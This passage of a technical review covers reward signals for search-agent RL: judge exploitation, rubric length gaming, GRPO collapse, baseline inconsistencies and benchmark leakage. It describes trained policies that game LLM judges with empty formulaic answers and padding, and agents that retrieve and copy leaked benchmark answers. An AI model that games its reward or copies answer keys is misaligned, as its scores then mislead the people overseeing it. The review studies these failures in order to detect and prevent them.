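*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a policy that degenerated into writing short openings that announced a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently rewarded these responses, even though its task was to compare each one with a reference answer.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. They predict it from a pattern's exposure, the number of times per training step that the untrained policy would earn reward with it:

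exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts it

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1 accepted responses per step. A pattern that appears in 1% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The policy should exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge accepts the other at a higher rate.

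In one experiment, researchers planted 14 empty or formulaic patterns in a policy's fine-tuning data, then trained the policy on mathematics against seven judges. The policy exploited patterns in 12 of the main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In four further runs, a rule rejected one pattern, and the policy exploited a different one.

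Policies can exploit a judge even if it grades ordinary answers accurately. Two related judges were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate on such answers. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Most honest attempts at these problems fail, so a trick that the judge accepts is often the only success in its group, and GRPO gives such rare successes the largest advantages. Open-ended research questions may carry the same risk if the judge rejects most honest reports.

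Planting the patterns limits what these results show. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the patterns, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps in runs without planted patterns. Developers of search agents could still use the method by counting how often the untrained policy retrieves each kind of misleading page and multiplying that by the judge's acceptance rate for that kind.

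### Longer answers and gamed rubrics

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) lists documented biases in LLM judges, including sensitivity to an answer's length, style and position, and a preference for their own output. Even when a judge's bias is mild, training on its scores can make the policy strongly favor the kind of answer the judge prefers.

Rubrics can encourage length even when the judge applies them correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the answers.

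Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The judges made the same kinds of mistake throughout training. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. The other 29% were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, in almost the same proportions.

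Even with the strong judge, training on the rubrics made the answers worse in other respects. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when it graded without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for including something. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

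Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The panel also consists of models, so human readers might judge the longer answers differently. The incentive to write longer answers would be at least as strong for a search agent, which can always retrieve another fact to include.

### Signs to watch during training

Developers can track the signs below by comparing recent rollouts with rollouts from the start of training.

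| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises, but scores from a held-out judge or human graders do not | The policy is exploiting the training judge | Have people read the answers on which the scores differ most |
| Queries for different questions become more alike | The policy has found wording whose results please the judge | See whether the queries still find the facts that each question needs |
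| A few websites supply a growing share of the documents | The judge overrates those sites | Have people grade pages from those sites and from others |
| Answers get longer | Extra text satisfies more criteria | Cut the answers without removing needed facts and grade them again |
| Citations per claim increase | The reward favours more sources | Check whether the added sources support the claim independently |
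| The same opening, structure or self-praise appears on unrelated questions | The policy has found a template that pleases the judge | Remove the repeated text and grade the answers again |

The experiments described above directly support the signs based on diverging scores, longer answers and templates. The signs based on queries, websites and citations are inferred from how search rewards work, and they also have innocent explanations. For example, a policy that answers medical questions may favour a few websites because they are the best sources.

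Removing text from an answer is also a useful way to test rubric scores. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that a judge can still credit a criterion after the evidence for it is removed. This credit can turn a negative GRPO advantage into a positive one.

### Stronger judges and several judges

Using a stronger judge has the best experimental support, although it only reduces the problem. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, compared with 76% to 83% for the weak one, and led to much less exploitation. In Wang's experiments, policies fooled the larger judges in each model family less often. But size alone doesn't reliably predict resistance, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families differed widely in how much policies eventually fooled them. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a larger non-reasoning judge only postponed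 the hacking.

Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. If two judges each accept 30% of bad answers, both accept the same bad answer only 9% of the time when their errors are independent, but 30% of the time when their errors are identical. The refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b also fooled GPT-4.1, so developers can't assume independence, even between models from different generations. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that ensembles are an established defence for reward models trained on preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for evaluation, so their results don't show how well it would work as a reward.

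### Changing the rubric or retraining the judge

Yang and colleagues made the target less predictable by removing a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. All rollouts for a question were scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remained comparable. The table shows the average score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter policy over steps 400 to 600.

| Test questions | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
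|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Randomly removing criteria requires no extra judge calls, but it only slowed the decline. With half the criteria removed, the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Random removal also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for false claims. Negative criteria like DR Tulu's address that gap more directly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping related criteria and requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group, so that it can't earn credit for the easy ones alone.

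Periodic retraining would let the judge learn from the policy's latest exploits, but there is little evidence that this works. WebRL, a system for training agents that operate websites, trains its reward model on the policy's own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey that covers WebRL, still describes robustness under sustained training as an open problem. Retraining also needs reliable new labels, because a judge trained on labels from a model that the policy already fools will learn to reward the same exploits.

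### Held-out checks and early stopping

A held-out judge can reveal exploitation, though it doesn't prevent it. It should come from a different model family than the training judge and its teacher model, and developers shouldn't use its scores to tune the policy. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation for this reason. The judge also needs a held-out test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's prompt until it matched 80% of human labels on a small subset, but only 51.9% on the full set.

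Cost limits how often developers can run such checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it every 20 steps rather than on every rollout. Having people read a sample of answers is even more expensive, but reading the outputs exposed the bogus refusals.

Early stopping works when the evaluation used to decide when to stop is reliable. On the science questions, stopping near step 200 would have avoided the policy's later 21.5-point drop. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern on HealthBench, where the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

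They also propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software then computes how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)

The log probabilities are averages per token. If they are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.2. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run. But the gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect that the rubric is incomplete.

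Using a strong judge's score to decide when to stop training can also fail. In the experiment with reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's score never indicated a problem, and it rose fastest when the policy had found its exploit.

### Mixing in questions with known answers

Developers can include some questions with known answers, so that a program can measure accuracy without a judge. If accuracy on these questions falls while the judge's scores for open-ended reports rise, something is probably wrong. Counting accuracy on these questions toward the training reward also reinforces correct answers. Wang's comparison supports checkable rewards in general, since the larger policy improved when a program supplied the reward but not when a judge did. However, he compared the two rewards in separate runs and didn't test a mixture.

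Mixing in questions with known answers may protect open-ended answers only weakly. GRPO compares rollouts for the same question, so a question about someone's birthplace can't lower the advantage of a padded literature review. Factual questions discourage a trick only if the policy uses it on both kinds of question. A policy that can tell them apart could answer the factual questions honestly and keep exploiting the judge on the rest. Some questions with known answers should therefore look open-ended. For example, they could ask for a report on a subject whose key facts experts have already established.

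## How far the reported gains can be trusted

Most papers on rewards for search agents compare their model with Search-R1. Many copy its scores from an earlier paper, so part of a reported gain can come from the choice of baseline.

### Seven scores for one baseline

With a 3-billion-parameter model, Samarinas and colleagues list Search-R1 at 8.8% exact match on Bamboogle and their own system, SLATE, at 36.1%, a gain of 27.3 points. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CriticSearch, list Search-R1 at 17.6% when it starts from the base version of Qwen2.5 and 24.0% when it starts from the Instruct version. Against those scores, SLATE's gain would be 18.5 or 12.1 points.

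One reason is that Search-R1 is four models, because Jin and colleagues trained both versions of Qwen2.5 with both PPO and GRPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reprints all four sets of scores. The table adds three from the CriticSearch paper.

| Search-R1 or equivalent, 3 billion parameters | Bamboogle | Average of four multi-step sets |
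|---|---|---|
| PPO, base | 8.8 | 17.4 |
| GRPO, base | 12.8 | 19.1 |
| Base, as listed in the CriticSearch paper | 17.6 | 19.4 |
| GRPO, Instruct | 23.2 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, as listed in the CriticSearch paper | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| PPO, Instruct | 26.4 | 25.3 |
| CriticSearch trained without its critic, base | 32.8 | 31.0 |

SLATE uses GRPO, but its baseline matches the PPO base model on all seven question sets, and that model has the lowest multi-step average of the four. The two Search-R1 rows in the CriticSearch paper match none of the four. The CriticSearch paper's base-model scores for StepSearch are identical to those in the SLATE paper, so Zhang and colleagues may have copied their baselines from an earlier publication. StepSearch's reported score on Bamboogle also differs between papers, with Deng and colleagues listing 25.8% and the other two papers listing 32.8%.

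The low scores are probably not evaluation errors. When Jayadas and colleagues retested the published 3-billion-parameter GRPO models, the averages came within 2.5 points of the original figures. Deng and colleagues observe that the 3-billion-parameter base model tends to search only once, which would explain why it scores little better than RAG on questions that need two searches. Any method that gets it to search twice will therefore appear to produce a large gain.

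The last row of the table is the most useful baseline for CriticSearch because Zhang and colleagues trained that model themselves and removed only the critic. CriticSearch's average is 14.9 points above the Search-R1 base model in their main comparison but only 3.3 points above the model without the critic. At 7 billion parameters, the gains over these two baselines are 2.9 and 3.1 points, so the choice of baseline hardly matters there.

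SLATE has no equivalent control at 3 billion parameters, because its ablation used the larger model. Samarinas and colleagues also trained with LoRA, a method that updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The comparison with Search-R1's published scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Retrained baselines can fail too

Retraining every baseline under the same conditions is better than copying scores, provided the baselines work under those conditions. In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) trained their system (SARL) and four other search agents on the same 45,000 questions. They used 7-billion-parameter models and allowed up to 32 turns per question. SARL averaged 42.9% over ten question sets, compared with 34.5% for the best baseline.

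Some of the baselines performed suspiciously badly. AutoRefine collapsed to fewer than one search per question and averaged 36.2% on the usual seven question sets, as judged by GPT-4.1. Liang and colleagues' AutoRefine model averaged 40.5% on the stricter exact-match test, with less than half as many parameters. The RAG baseline scored 11.4% on TriviaQA, while a model answering from memory scored 52.3%. RAG used a base model and the memory test used an Instruct model, which may explain part of this gap.

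The instability is a useful finding about long searches, but a comparison with an agent that has stopped searching is weak evidence of which reward is better.

### What 125 questions can show

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 40% on Bamboogle's 125 questions has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8.6 points either way.

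A comparison of two models on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions on which they differ matter. Suppose that model A alone is right on 15 questions and model B alone is right on 10. A leads by five questions, or 4 points. The standard error of this lead is

√(15 + 10 − 5²/125) / 125 = 0.040

The 95% interval runs from about −4 to 12 points. Coin flips would split 25 questions at least this unevenly 42% of the time. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, a 3-point lead needs about 850 questions for its 95% interval to exclude zero, and a 1-point lead needs about 7,700.

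Most gains in this literature are between 1 and 5 points, which is too small for Bamboogle alone to establish. Bamboogle also has a large effect on averages for its size. In the evaluation by Jayadas and colleagues, it supplied 0.24% of the questions but counted for a seventh of the average. Given the standard error above, chance on Bamboogle alone can move an average over seven datasets by 1.1 points either way, and an average over four by 2 points.

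### Variation between training runs

These calculations cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Retraining the same model with another random seed changes the order of the training questions and the rollouts the policy samples, which can affect the results just as much.

Jayadas and colleagues made three runs with each reward, and Bamboogle scores for the same reward differed by about 10 points. With exact match as the reward, for example, scores ranged from 20.8% to 31.2%, although some runs were longer than others. When the team limited all runs to 180 steps, average scores across the seven datasets still varied by 3.0 to 5.2 points between runs with the same reward.

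IG-Search's 2.5-point gain over AutoRefine is among the better-supported results because it is several times the standard deviation across either system's repeat runs. VERITAS also has repeat runs, but its baseline doesn't, and the papers on ECA, CW-GRPO, DR Tulu and DeepRubric don't report any. Results may vary less between runs for larger models.

Lee and colleagues average the scores of four sampled answers to each question. This reduces the effect of randomness in a trained model's answers but doesn't show how much the results of a second training run would differ.

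### Why GRPO training collapses

Training failures also affect the baselines, including the GRPO version of Search-R1, whose reward eventually collapses. Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to "lazy likelihood displacement", in which the probability that the policy assigns to correct rollouts stagnates or falls, although the updates should raise it.

Suppose two rollouts on the perfume question both begin by searching for the singer behind Curious. One then correctly answers McComb, and the other incorrectly answers Kentwood. GRPO raises the probability of every token in the first rollout and lowers it for every token in the second, including the sensible query they share. The two updates conflict because the model represents the queries in almost the same way. The negative update can be stronger if the policy gave the failed rollout a low probability, since unlikely tokens produce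 larger gradients.

Search makes both conditions common. By step 140 of a run on Natural Questions, about 60% of failed rollouts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful rollout. Retrieved passages also differ from text the policy would write itself, so the policy is less certain about what to write next. Its uncertainty grew with each additional round of search.

The process then feeds on itself. Lower probabilities increase the influence of failed rollouts, which lowers the probabilities further. Deng and colleagues call this a "death spiral" and describe three phases:

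1. The probability of correct rollouts stays almost flat while the reward rises.
2. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability falls slowly, but the reward continues to rise.
3. After step 120, the probability drops sharply, the gradients grow rapidly and the reward collapses.

To measure the effect of individual updates, the team took 50 training questions, generated eight rollouts for each, and kept those with both correct and incorrect rollouts. They applied one GRPO update per question, resetting the model each time. At steps 120 to 140, the update made the correct rollouts less likely for more than half of these questions. Rollout length and the share of valid searches barely changed before the collapse, so longer rollouts or extra searches don't explain it.

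### Preventing the collapse

The remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a good action less likely. An action is one turn of the policy's own text, such as its reasoning and the query that follows. For every rollout with an advantage of zero or more, the software compares each token's probability before and after the update. If the action as a whole has become less likely, its penalty is

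Σ max(0, log p_old − log p_new)

summed over the action's tokens. Suppose that the log probabilities of three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The total is −0.3, so the penalty applies, and it equals 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the changes were −0.1, +0.3 and −0.1, the action would have become more likely overall and there would be no penalty.

The algorithm averages these penalties over the tokens and adds the result to the GRPO loss with a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse of a 3-billion-parameter model from about step 200 to step 220. The table shows average exact match over seven question sets.

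| Policy | Search-R1 with GRPO | With LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, base | 0.312 | 0.440 |
| 3 billion parameters, Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| 7 billion parameters, base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| 7 billion parameters, Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The 3-billion-parameter base model needed a variant with a weaker penalty on answer tokens, which encourages further searching. It reached 0.360 with the standard penalty.

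The size of the gain again depends on the baseline. The paper reports a 45.2% relative improvement over GRPO for the 3-billion-parameter base model, but this figure matches the PPO baseline of 0.303, and the improvement over GRPO's 0.312 is 41%. At 7 billion parameters, Search-R1 reached 0.431 with PPO, so LLDS improves on the best published Search-R1 result by 4.9 points, not 13.

The GRPO scores come from the last good checkpoints before collapse, so some of the gain comes from longer stable training. The penalty's success also doesn't prove that displacement causes the collapse, because the penalty restrains policy changes in general.

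LLDS rewards only exact match and uses no step rewards, yet its averages are higher than SLATE's 0.396 at 3 billion parameters and 0.461 at 7 billion. Its base models also scored higher than CriticSearch on the four multi-step sets, with 37.2% and 42.4% against 34.3% and 38.4%. These comparisons across papers have the weaknesses already described, but they suggest that step rewards may help partly by keeping training stable. Adding SLATE's or CriticSearch's rewards to an already stable optimiser would show whether they also teach the model to search better.

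### Small models, an old Wikipedia and short answers

Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and questions with answers of a few words. Results from one model family may not generalise, which is why the DR Tulu team included a random-reward control. The questions also partly test memory. In the figures that Deng and colleagues reprint, the 7-billion-parameter model answers 40.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly without searching.

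The Wikipedia copy is also an easier source than the live web. It contains no advertising pages and few conflicting versions of the same fact, and it never changes between runs. A policy trained on it gets little practice at choosing between sources.

Lee and colleagues tested SARL on three harder sets, GAIA, FRAMES and BrowseComp-Plus, and report an average relative gain of 27.9% over the best baselines. Almost all of it comes from FRAMES, where SARL scored 26.1% and the best baseline 17.6%. On BrowseComp-Plus the lead was 0.6 points. On GAIA, SARL scored 5.3%, the same as two baselines. The agents had to answer GAIA's questions from the 2018 Wikipedia copy, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they would do research on the web.

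Writing long reports is a different task, and Search-R1 did poorly at it in DR Tulu's tests. Accuracy scores also don't measure other changes in behaviour. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning for search can weaken a model's trained refusals of harmful requests.

### When the same judge gives the reward and the test score

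SLATE and CriticSearch use judges in training but exact match in testing. A policy that learned to exploit their judges would gain nothing on the test unless it also answered more questions correctly. Their accuracy results are therefore more trustworthy than scores from the training judge.

HiPRAG's search-error rates, VERITAS's faithfulness scores and DR Tulu's results on ResearchQA lack this protection. A different judge may miss the same errors as the training judge, so having people grade a sample is still the best check for long reports.

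### Finding the answer key on the web

Live web search creates another problem because benchmark questions and their answers are often online, so an agent can find the answers and copy them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six medical benchmarks. It mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, where some of the team work.

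Leakage can take three forms. In the mildest, search results include pages that host benchmarks or exam questions. In the second, the agent retrieves the wording or source of the question without its answer. In the most serious, it retrieves both the question and the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the most serious cases, and on one human-labelled benchmark it found 83% of them with no false positives.

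The agent retrieved explicit answers for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark that many websites have copied. The rate was between 1% and 8% on the other five benchmarks. The agent usually adopted an answer once it had found one. On MedMCQA, it had the right answer in 19% of cases at the turn when it retrieved the leaked answer and in 79% one turn later. The 19% figure is low partly because the team counted a turn without an answer as wrong.

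Leakage affects overall scores less than these rates suggest. Leaving out the MedMCQA questions with leaked answers lowers the agent's accuracy from about 87% to 85%. Web search raised accuracy on that benchmark by 15 points, so leakage probably explains only part of the gain.

The paper's main figure, an inflation of up to 4%, is less well supported. It is for 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions without any sign of leakage (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap could be due to chance or to differences in question difficulty.

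Commercial agents also find leaked answers. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have raised its score. On a benchmark where the model scores lower without search, the same leakage rate could raise its score much more.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing all agents on the same closed collection of documents, publishing their search logs, and restricting access to benchmark answers. A closed collection must also exclude the answers. Valyu, an agent that appears to favour curated sources, had no leaks on MedQA but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the PubMed database.

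Leakage could distort training as well. If a training question and its answer are both online, exact match rewards the policy for finding that page, and GRPO makes similar queries more likely. The policy would then learn to search for answer keys, which don't exist for new questions.

### What a convincing comparison would contain

A convincing comparison of reward signals would meet these conditions:

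1. **Only the reward differs.** Every version starts from the same model and uses the same questions, search engine, optimiser and limits on searching. The researchers tune each version equally.

2. **The baselines are strong.** They include an outcome-only reward with a stable optimiser, such as GRPO with LLDS. For a judge-based reward, they also include a control with randomly shuffled grades.

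3. **Each reward has several training runs.** If runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as AutoRefine's did in Liang and colleagues' tests, two runs per reward give the difference a standard error of 0.8 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, closer to what Jayadas and colleagues observed, it takes eight runs per reward to reach a standard error of 1 point.

4. **The test is large and separate.** It has thousands of questions, and the researchers choose checkpoints on a different set. They report intervals for paired differences and give the result with and without Bamboogle.

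5. **The costs are visible.** The paper reports rollouts, searches, judge calls and GPU-hours, and compares the rewards at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of steps.

6. **The tests resemble the intended use.** For web research, this means recent questions, more than one model family, and a saved copy of the web without benchmark answers. For long reports, people who don't know which reward produced each report grade a sample, and a judge from another model family grades the rest.

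7. **The researchers check for side effects.** They test whether answers still depend on the retrieved evidence and whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and they publish complete rollouts so that others can look for exploits.
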